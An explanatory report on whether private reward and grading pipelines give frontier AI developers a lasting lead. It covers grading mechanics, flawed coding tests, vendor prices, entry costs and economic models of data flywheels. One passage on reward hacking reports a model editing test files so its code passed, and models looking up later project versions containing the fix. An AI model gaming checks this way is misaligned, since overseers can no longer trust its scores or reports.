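# Do proprietary reward and grading pipelines concentrate frontier AI development?

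## What are reward and grading pipelines, and what would concentration mean?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights first by training the model to predict text and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grading pipeline is everything used to produce those scores, including the graders, stored tasks, programs that generate new tasks, and checks that remove bad ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build the most capable models keep most of this private.

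That secrecy has prompted the claim that if good graders are scarce and a few companies own them, a rival with enough chips and engineers might still fail to catch up. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) called high-quality data for this kind of training "the moat". Whether they are right depends on how the pipeline works and what counts as concentration.

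### The training loop

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups that build training environments, at younger AI companies and at frontier developers. They wrote up the results for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. They define a task as a prompt that sets an objective, together with a grader that checks whether the model met it. An environment consists of the actions open to the model and the files, software or simulated website it acts on. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

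The model attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. In the form that *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives, each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

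*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then makes the first and third attempts more likely and the other two less likely. Patel and AJ expect the large laboratories to use private variants of an older method, PPO, so GRPO illustrates the logic but may not be the method those laboratories use.

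If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the task's pass rate. This chance is highest when the model passes half the time. With eight attempts, a task at a 50% pass rate yields a usable group more than 99% of the time. At a 2% pass rate the figure is about 15%, and raising the number of attempts to 64 brings it to about 73% but takes eight times as much computation. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from interviewees, several of whom wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One source suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

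According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training, and groups in which every attempt passes become more common as the model improves. A task's value for training therefore depends on which model is attempting it, and a task too easy for the leader may suit a company some months behind. A better grader can recover some training signal when every attempt gets the same result. *RLVP* (2026) describes four attempts at one bug fix that all fail the hidden test. The model learns nothing from them if they are scored only on the outcome, but adding a bonus for measurable progress and a penalty for destructive commands gives them different scores.

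### One coding task, start to finish

Django is a widely used open-source toolkit for building websites. One of its change requests became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI released in 2024. The set is designed to test models, but coding tasks for training are built in much the same way.

The model receives the code from before the change and the text of the request. Here the request is for Django to supply the password through a particular environment variable (a named setting that one program passes to another) when it opens a session with a PostgreSQL database. In a typical training set-up, such as the one in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), the model can view and edit files, run commands and tests, and submit its change. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a typical attempt takes 15 to 50 such actions, and the model makes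 8 to 16 attempts per problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the model's solutions are graded. Each problem has two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

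The Django test accepts some incorrect solutions. Environment variables must be text, so a correct solution converts the password to text before passing it on. But the test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 submitted solutions that skip the conversion and pass the test, but fail when the password is a number.

Suppose a model in training makes eight attempts at this task. Three are correct, three omit the conversion, and two crash. The grader records six passes and two failures. All six passing attempts get an advantage of about +0.58, so training strengthens the faulty solution as much as the correct one.

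This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the task was meant to require. A model can do this without trying to cheat. Patel and AJ describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on another. The arm flipped the block over instead. Other cases look more like cheating. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test files so that its code would pass, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned of models that look up later versions of a project, where the fix already exists. Their interviewees consistently said that robustness against reward hacking is the most important mark of quality, and that it takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

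Weak tests seem to be common even in carefully checked collections. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the reference solutions to behave differently and found that for 77% of the problems, at least one altered version still passed. That figure measures how many problems have gaps in their tests, not how often models' incorrect solutions pass because of them. When they re-graded the ten best coding systems with added tests, the systems' solve rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

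Graders also reject valid answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. In one, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a good solution that uses another name fails. The rate for the whole set is presumably lower, since OpenAI chose problems the model struggled with. Tightening tests can make this worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 problems because those tests were tied to details of the reference solution. Good graders might be worth owning in large part because it is hard to build one that accepts every valid answer and rejects every invalid one.

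### Kinds of grader

Tests work well for grading code. Math answers are usually graded by a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer, so the model earns the reward for a correct answer regardless of how it got there. Researchers call both kinds of reward "verifiable".

Many useful tasks have no answer key. The older way to grade them is with a learned reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of responses, as *RubricHub* (2026) describes. A reward model can score any response, but it only imitates human judgement, and a model trained against it for long enough may find responses that the reward model overrates. *Structure Over Scale* lists avoiding this over-optimisation as an advantage of using answers that can be checked. Patel and AJ attribute the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on user preferences.

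The newer solution is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a second language model applies to each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to subjects without verifiable answers but make it depend heavily on the model acting as judge. Developers can also combine methods. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model scores each output on five criteria, and for part of the data a fixed program also marks the output right or wrong, which limits reward hacking.

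This distinction affects who can own each kind of grading material. Anyone can collect tests from public code, but preference data comes most easily to a company with many users, and rubrics in specialised fields need experts. OpenAI, for example, engaged more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for a set of healthcare evaluations.

### Graders, verifier corpora and task generators

A grader scores attempts. A verifier corpus is a stored collection of tasks, each with a working grader or a checked answer. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a public corpus built at the cloud company Nebius. The team started with about 580,000 candidate changes from some 21,000 public code repositories. For each repository, an AI agent worked out how to install the software and run its tests. The team then ran the full tests before and after the human fix, and kept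 a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the results held across three repeated runs. Three language models also all had to rate the problem description as clear enough to act on. This left 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, under 6% of the starting pool.

A synthetic task generator makes new tasks instead of collecting old ones. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 working projects by introducing faults into them. The line between collecting and generating is loose, since Badertdinov and colleagues released over 120,000 additional tasks with descriptions written by a language model. Still, an owner can use up a corpus as models improve, but can keep making new tasks with a generator. A lasting lead could depend on either one alone.

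### The economic terms

A fixed cost does not grow with sales. Writing a grader costs the same whether the resulting model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, which favours the developer with the most revenue to spread that cost over.

Tasks and graders are also non-rival, meaning that one firm's use leaves as much for everyone else, whereas a chip busy with one company's training run is unavailable to another's. Tasks are still excludable, because their owner can keep others out through secrecy or contract. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to environments and tasks cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller who could otherwise supply four or five laboratories would charge about that much to make up for lost sales, so the premium shows that exclusivity is expensive, but not whether it gives the buyer a lead.

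A barrier to entry is anything that keeps new competitors out. Economists use the term broadly for any large cost of getting started, and narrowly for costs that newcomers bear but established firms did not. An expensive corpus that anyone can commission is a barrier only in the broad sense, while one that depends on years of private user data may also be a barrier in the narrow sense.

### Measuring concentration

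One measure of concentration is the number of developers at the frontier, meaning those whose best model is at or near the highest general capability of the time. The count depends heavily on the yardstick and the date. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. In the first week of November, Google led with a new model that scored 60 (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). By 17 November, Anthropic was first again and OpenAI second (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

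The results differ on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report, listed Google in the top three places for 16–22 November, Meta fourth and Anthropic only seventh. The margins on Arena are small. In March, Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, found four companies within 25 rating points of one another. Under the standard chess-style formula, a 25-point advantage means winning about 54% of votes.

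A second measure is how far behind the next developers are, preferably in months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private tests or held-out answers, the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12. A four-month lag also covers a larger difference in ability when progress is fast.

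The third measure is how revenue is divided among firms. Competition economists often square each firm's percentage share and add the results. The total is about 1,670 for six equal firms, but 3,300 if two of the six have 40% each and the other four have 5% each. Revenue can become concentrated while capability does not, if customers stay with a supplier out of habit or because switching is costly, so the two need to be tracked separately.

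### What would count as evidence

None of these measures can establish a cause. Leading developers also have more chips, money and experienced staff, any of which could produce the same pattern. If private pipelines are responsible, more specific patterns should appear. Among developers with similar computing power, those with better pipelines should stay ahead. Lags should be longest where graders are private and hard to build, as in specialised office work, and shortest where public tests are plentiful. Leads should also have lengthened as reinforcement learning took up more of training.

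On that last point, the early record counts against the claim. Epoch AI found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped its capability index for about a year, and that no later model up to mid-2026 led for much more than three months. GPT-4's lead came before the current wave of reinforcement learning, which began with OpenAI's o1. But the lead could rotate among a few companies with private pipelines while outsiders remain unable to catch up, so how far outsiders lag is the better test. Even a short lag would not necessarily mean that the graders are worth little. A follower can train on the outputs of a leader's model, a practice called distillation, and so benefit from the leader's graders without having them.

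Entry by wealthy outsiders can also be read as evidence either way. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that SpaceX's Grok 4.6 had drawn roughly level with an OpenAI model on the Intelligence Index and that Meta had become competitive at much lower prices, although one portfolio manager it quoted would not say that either had caught up. So the frontier was open to some newcomers, but along the way Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a coding tool. If the two companies spent that money to get access to such data, the pipeline is a real barrier and a very expensive one to overcome. If they mainly wanted people and customers, their return to the top is evidence against the claim.

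## Who builds the graders and tasks, and what do they cost?

A developer without a grading pipeline can buy much of one. Dozens of companies sell tasks, graders and environments, mostly in private and mostly to a handful of AI developers. The best public evidence on prices is still an interview study that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people, half on calls and half in writing, and another four people sanity-checked the results. The sample is small and anonymous, and some interviewees sell environments, so those interviewees benefit if developers expect to pay a lot. However, a researcher at one of the younger AI companies gave the same price range for a task as a founder who sells tasks.

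### The suppliers

The largest suppliers, such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake, recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to write tasks, work out solutions and draft rubrics. Customers pay partly for supervision and quality checks, but one founder told Barber and Denain that the main attraction is that "they have the guys". These firms can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

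Most of the money goes on wages. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site, and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. If two-thirds of the price reaches the expert, a $2,000 task pays for three hours and twenty minutes of such a lawyer's time, and a legal task that takes a full day to write and check would cost nearly $5,000.

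A second group is start-ups that specialise in environments. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them in January. Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a shopping or delivery site. Others imitate whole workplaces. Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with code, support tickets and email, and its investors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

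Investors have since bid up the sector. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. But valuations are poor evidence of what developers pay. A Chinese company valued at $1 billion had $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. The two groups of suppliers are also starting to merge. Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*.

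Software companies are a third source, since a company like Salesforce or Slack knows the quirks of its own product better than outsiders copying it. Barber and Denain point to partnerships such as Anthropic's with the biology software company Benchling, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They don't know the terms, but think it likely that the partners help build environments or tasks. Google is unusual in being both a frontier developer and the owner of Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need replicas of them. Kourabi and Patel report that it has tightened limits on scraping products like Gmail, which makes copying them harder for everyone else.

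### Why developers build some tasks and buy others

Developers' own staff are the remaining source. Barber and Denain's interviewees said developers build in-house to avoid paying a vendor's margin, to keep training priorities confidential, and to use expertise they already have, above all in AI research. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a rough ceiling on what developers can save by avoiding a vendor's margin. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team and that xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it launched.

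Confidentiality matters because a developer's orders reveal what it is trying to teach its models. When Meta took its stake in Scale AI, whose revenue had exceeded $1.4 billion the year before, several other laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not see what data they wanted. Security breaches can also expose this information. Hackers breached Mercor, another supplier, in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to America's already shrinking advantage in specialised data.

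Buying makes more sense when a developer needs many kinds of expert quickly and may not need them for long. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and say it is often a new company's first customer. They think it probably wants enough competing vendors to make environments a commodity, with the vendors' investors covering some of the cost. Managing so many suppliers takes work, so Anthropic requires most of them to use a common technical format. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and Google leaves much of the buying to individual research teams.

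If that reading of Anthropic's motives is right, at least one leading developer expects many environments to become cheap and interchangeable, which would make them a weak basis for a lasting lead. But Anthropic also signs exclusive contracts, and it would have little reason to pay extra for exclusivity if every environment were interchangeable. It may think only some environments are worth keeping from rivals.

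The sellers depend heavily on these few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor told investors it expects that share to fall below a third by 2030. Its customers already include open-model developers and large ordinary companies, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation. Mercor also plans to open an Asian office to attract more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

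### Prices and total spending

Published prices are for quite different goods. The Chinese figures below, from 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), are for records of people at work, which a developer may still have to turn into tasks with graders. Dollar equivalents assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 | Barber and Denain, from a seller and a researcher |
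| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain, from two sellers |
| One contract | $300,000 to $500,000, or over $1 million a quarter | Barber and Denain, from a researcher and a seller |
| Record of a real user's actions, China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |
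| Full record of a complex office job, China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 虎嗅网 |

Website replicas are cheap by industry standards. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models.

Total spending is harder to estimate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Figures from 2026 come largely from sellers. Mercor says it has reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, but that figure is one strong month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Its revenue from foundation-model companies in the first half of the year was about $560 million. Kourabi and Patel, who are analysts, put Surge at close to $1 billion a year. Mercor and Surge also sell other services,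 such as human ratings of model answers, so their revenues overstate what developers spend on tasks and graders. Another data company, micro1, said in October that it would spend $1 billion on company data for building environments.

Chinese developers buy from some of the same firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers every kind of labelling. Even if the true figure is half that, developers behind the frontier already spend heavily with the leaders' suppliers.

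### What entry would cost

At $200 to $2,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost a newcomer $20 million to $200 million. That many tasks is about four times the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek took from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

The newcomer also has to train on them. The usual estimate of that cost comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells tasks. They assume that one attempt produces 500,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, and that the developer uses each task in five training runs:

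500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

For 100,000 tasks, that comes to $240 million, though the estimate could be well off in either direction. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast for 2026. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would give $480 per task over all five runs, but tasks that take an agent many hours could use far more than 500,000. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues justify using this price by arguing that computing power spent on training could have served paying customers instead. That holds only if customers would have bought it, and a developer's own cost per token is presumably lower. If it were a third of the list price, training would cost $80 million.

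At face value, the tasks and training together cost $260 million to $440 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

| Cost for 100,000 tasks | Amount | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $20 million to $200 million | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Computing to train on them | $240 million | 1.3% |
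| Both | $260 million to $440 million | 1.4% to 2.3% |

OpenAI's total computing bill, which includes serving its customers, is larger still. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Any company with enough money to compete at the frontier can afford 100,000 tasks.

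But the leaders may have many more tasks than that. Anthropic's $1 billion, if it all went on tasks at $2,000 each, would buy 500,000 of them, and training on those would cost another $1.2 billion at Mechanize's rate. The total of $2.2 billion is nearly 12% of OpenAI's research computing, which most start-ups could not afford but a company like Meta could. At $200 each, the same $1 billion would buy five million tasks, which would cost $12 billion to train on. Erdil and colleagues' central argument for paying more per task is that when computing costs this much, a cheap, uninformative task wastes more money than it saves. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound to the extent that a higher price buys a better task.

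A narrower improvement costs much less. In a guide published in September, Mercor described training a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At Barber and Denain's prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor was reporting on a product it sells, and the gain was on one benchmark, but the result suggests that a follower can buy progress in a chosen field without matching a leader's whole collection of tasks.

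### What the entry cost leaves out

The calculation assumes that all 100,000 tasks work. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that making tasks work was the hard part. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but difficult to manage, and their work is difficult to check. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the job. 虎嗅网 describes a worse case in China, where an order worth 5 million yuan passed through layers of subcontractors until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled, and the other 95% was padding.

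Buyers there now test each vendor by ablation, which means training with and without that vendor's data and comparing the resulting models. They blacklist vendors that fail. Each comparison uses computing power and researchers' time, and a new buyer has to run many of them before it knows which vendors to trust. Handshake, a vendor, has tried to improve quality by employing about 800 experts full time.

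Discarded tasks raise the cost of each usable one. If half of the commissioned tasks are unusable, 100,000 good ones cost $40 million to $400 million. If nine in ten are unusable, they cost $200 million to $2 billion. Nobody seems to publish the failure rate for commissioned tasks. The Nebius team kept under 6% of its candidate coding tasks, but those came free from public projects, so discarding them wasted far less money than discarding tasks written by lawyers would. A bad task that nobody catches costs more than a discarded one because the developer also pays to train on it.

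A newcomer also has to know which tasks to commission. Auriel warns in *Auriel's RL Data Pet Peeves Mini-Series* that sound environments and well-written rubrics can still produce a model nobody cares about if the tasks don't match work that people pay for. Companies with many users have an advantage here. Kourabi and Patel say user data allowed the coding-tool makers Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources.

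Laboratories can also buy some of this knowledge. Ready-made datasets may cut the time Chinese laboratories spend testing training approaches, according to Forbes reporting relayed by EconoTimes. Foody writes that in Mercor's work for laboratories and for other companies, "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". Anthropic sometimes advises new vendors on how to build environments, and they can use that advice when building for other customers unless their contracts with Anthropic prevent it.

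## When does learning from data give a firm a lasting lead?

Leading developers can buy whatever a newcomer can buy from a vendor, and they also have more users. People who work with a chatbot or a coding agent leave behind requests, corrections and failed attempts, which a developer can turn into new tasks and graders. Those should improve the next model, and a better model should attract more users, a loop usually called a data flywheel. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) count data, computing power and talent among the key inputs to the market for large models.

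Economists have studied the same loop in search engines, maps and thermostats. In their models, the loop often produces a single winner, but that winner isn't always the firm that started with the most data.

### How much better an entrant has to be

The most useful model for this question is in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020). An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in each period. Each firm's product has a standalone value, which doesn't depend on data, and a learning value, which grows with each period in which the firm wins the customers. A firm with the worse product can still win by charging less, even below cost, and it will do so if the data it gains are worth enough later.

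Hagiu and Wright prove that whichever firm wins the first period wins all the later ones. The entrant is that firm if its standalone advantage is at least as large as this cutoff:

cutoff = (1 − δ) × (incumbent's discounted learning value − entrant's discounted learning value)

Each learning value is the total value the firm would create by winning every period from now on. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on the next period relative to the current one. Multiplying each total by 1 − δ turns it into a weighted average per period.

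Suppose learning makes a product worth $0, $6, $9 and then $10 more to each customer after 0, 1, 2 and 3 periods, and nothing further after that. The incumbent has finished learning and is at $10, while the entrant is at zero. If δ is 0.9, the first three periods carry weights of 10%, 9% and 8.1%, which leaves 72.9% for everything afterward. The entrant's average learning value is:

(10% × $0) + (9% × $6) + (8.1% × $9) + (72.9% × $10) = $8.56

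The incumbent's average is $10, so the cutoff is $1.44. An entrant that starts $10 behind on learning needs to be only $1.44 better in other respects.

For example, suppose the entrant is $2 better. In the first period its product is still $8 worse overall, so if the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant has to sell at $8 below cost. It loses $2 per customer in the second period, earns $1 in the third, and earns $2 in every period after that. These losses and profits are worth $5.59 per customer today at a δ of 0.9, so the entrant goes ahead, but they are worth −$8.25 at a δ of 0.5, so it stays out.

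| Case | δ | Entrant's average learning value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms learn up to $10 in three periods | 0.9 | $8.56 | $1.44 |
| The same, with less patient investors | 0.5 | $3.88 | $6.13 |
| The entrant's third period takes it to $12 | 0.9 | $10.02 | −$0.02 |
| Learning reaches $10 in ten equal steps | 0.9 | $5.86 | $4.14 |

A δ of 0.9 means that investors want a return of about 11% per period, and a δ of 0.5 means 100%. If a period lasts three months and capital costs 10% a year, δ is about 0.976 and the cutoff falls to $0.35. But δ also has to reflect the risk that the market changes before the entrant gets its money back. A 10% chance each quarter that a new technique makes the product worthless would lower δ to about 0.88 and raise the cutoff to $1.73. An incumbent's data therefore protect it best against rivals that are short of money or time. Meta's much lower prices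 in August 2026 are consistent with a rich entrant taking losses to enter the market, although they could also reflect lower costs.

In the third case, the entrant starts with no data and a product no better than the incumbent's, but it wins because it will eventually get more out of data, perhaps through a better training method. It wins by only two cents, but the result shows that the firms' current stocks of data don't determine which one wins. Hagiu and Wright also find that once both firms are learning, an advance that leaves both with less to learn helps the one behind.

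The fourth case shows the opposite danger. The total value of learning is still $10, but it takes ten periods to collect, and the cutoff nearly triples. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* uses smart thermostats as an example of fast learning. A thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to sell one, now faces serious competition. Driver-assistance systems take much longer to learn. A moderate amount of driving might get a collision warning to 90% accuracy, but 99.99% takes far more, and the final gains in accuracy are worth the most because lives depend on them. Tasks for training office agents could resemble either example. If companies will hand over their accounts only to an agent that almost never fails, the rare and awkward tasks in a leader's corpus may be worth more than all the common ones.

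The entrant's ability to cut prices matters a great deal. If both firms had to give their products away, customers would compare only what each offers today, and the entrant in the first case would need a full $10 advantage. Free chatbots come close to this situation. An entrant can more easily use a discount to win business customers who pay by the token.

Hagiu and Wright make the strong assumptions that all customers have the same tastes, so one firm sells to everybody, and that both firms know exactly how much each can learn. In practice, an entrant's investors have to guess how much it can learn. In their model, firms also get data only through sales, whereas an AI developer can buy tasks before it has any customers, which favours entrants.

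### One customer's data or everyone's

The learning discussed so far is across users, meaning that each customer's data improve the product for all customers. In Google Maps, for example, data on each driver's speed improve the traffic forecast for the others. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as with the thermostat.

AI developers can use data to improve a model for all their customers or for just one. Turning users' failed coding requests into tasks and training the next general model on them benefits every customer, while adapting a model to one bank's documents benefits only that bank. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, used the business version of ChatGPT as an example of the second kind. A customised model improves as the customer's employees use it, but those improvements don't carry over to the general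 model. He asked how easily such a customer could switch to Anthropic's Claude.

The formula for the cutoff is the same in both cases, but under within-user learning firms compete for each customer separately. An incumbent that has served the bank for three years has a head start there, but not with a hospital that has never bought from either firm. Within-user learning can therefore concentrate revenue, by making customers hard to win away, while still letting rivals compete to build the best model.

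Within-user learning is also less profitable for the winner than across-user learning with the same learning curve. Customers who expect to become dependent on a supplier want a lower price at the start, and Hagiu and Wright show that the winner has to offer one. With across-user learning, no single customer's choice affects the firms' future positions, so customers don't demand that discount.

### When customers follow one another

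Data flywheels differ from network effects, though people often describe them that way. A messaging app is more useful when more people are on it, so each person's choice depends on what others are likely to choose. With pure across-user learning, a customer who can switch freely only has to compare today's products.

Hagiu and Wright identify three situations in which customers' expectations about other customers matter. In the first, the product improves while people are using it, as cloud software does. In the second, customers pay once and keep the product for years. In the third, the product learns both from its users as a whole and from each user individually. A customer who switches then loses what the product has learned about them, so they want to start with the supplier whose product they expect other customers to improve. An AI assistant that remembers its user and also trains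 on pooled data would fit the third situation, even if it were free.

Expectations matter a lot in the first situation. With the numbers above and δ at 0.9, the entrant needs a standalone advantage of $0.49 if customers settle on whichever firm is best for them as a group, but $1.44 if each assumes that everyone else will stay with the incumbent. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright doubt that such expectations play a large role for ordinary consumers, who rarely see how the product learns. They also think data advantages are usually easier to overcome than true network effects, because buying data is easier than acquiring customers.

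When expectations play no part, the market outcome in their model is efficient. The firm that would create the most value over time can also afford the biggest early discounts, so it wins. Persistent dominance alone would then not be evidence that the wrong firm had won.

Customers can still end up worse off when the winner's product improves. The winner charges just enough to leave them indifferent between the two products, so they get only what the loser would have offered. Suppose an entrant has a standalone advantage of $1, which is below the $1.44 cutoff, so it loses. One period of customers would still put it ahead for good, so it is willing to sell at $4.59 below cost to win them, and the incumbent has to match that offer. If the incumbent's learning were worth $11 instead of $10, one period would no longer be enough, and the entrant would stop offering the discount. The incumbent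 could then charge $5.59 more for a product that is $1 better, leaving each customer $4.59 worse off per period. Making leaders share their data is one possible remedy, but Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can also hurt customers.

### Why some markets tip

A less comfortable result for entrants comes from Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*. Their two firms can't compete on price. They take turns investing in quality, and improvement is cheaper for the firm with more users. Raising quality by an amount x costs:

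γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data helps. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.4 and the firms care only about current revenue. On a scale where a quality lead of 1 captures the whole market, a firm with 70% of users would choose to improve by 0.38 and a firm with 30% by 0.22. The quality gap would then grow, which would move the shares further apart and make the next round more unequal.

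Prüfer and Schottmüller show that almost any initial difference in quality eventually tips such a market to one firm. If α is at least 0.5, a firm that has lost all its users can no longer profit from investing, so it gives up. The winner then stops innovating, or nearly so, because it could respond to any new challenge at lower cost than the challenger would face. Even a new firm with better technology may lose, or never enter. Frontier AI has not followed this pattern so far, since investment has risen steeply and different firms have repeatedly taken the lead.

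Prüfer and Schottmüller's result differs from Hagiu and Wright's partly because entrants can't use discounts to attract their first users, and partly because quality has no upper limit. If it had one, Prüfer and Schottmüller explain, the leader would improve more slowly as it got close, and a follower that kept some customers would catch up. Decay in quality also works against tipping, because a leader has more quality to lose. With γ at 1 and α at 0.4, their proof that the market tips requires that quality fall by less than about 9.5% per period without new investment.

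A model learns nothing from a task it always passes, so there seems to be a limit to what it can gain from training tasks in any one subject, but general capability has no obvious limit. A leader might therefore stay ahead by carrying its advantage from one subject to the next before followers catch up in the first. Prüfer and Schottmüller call markets linked in this way "connected". Their example is Google, which had already collected a huge number of search queries about places when it launched Google Maps.

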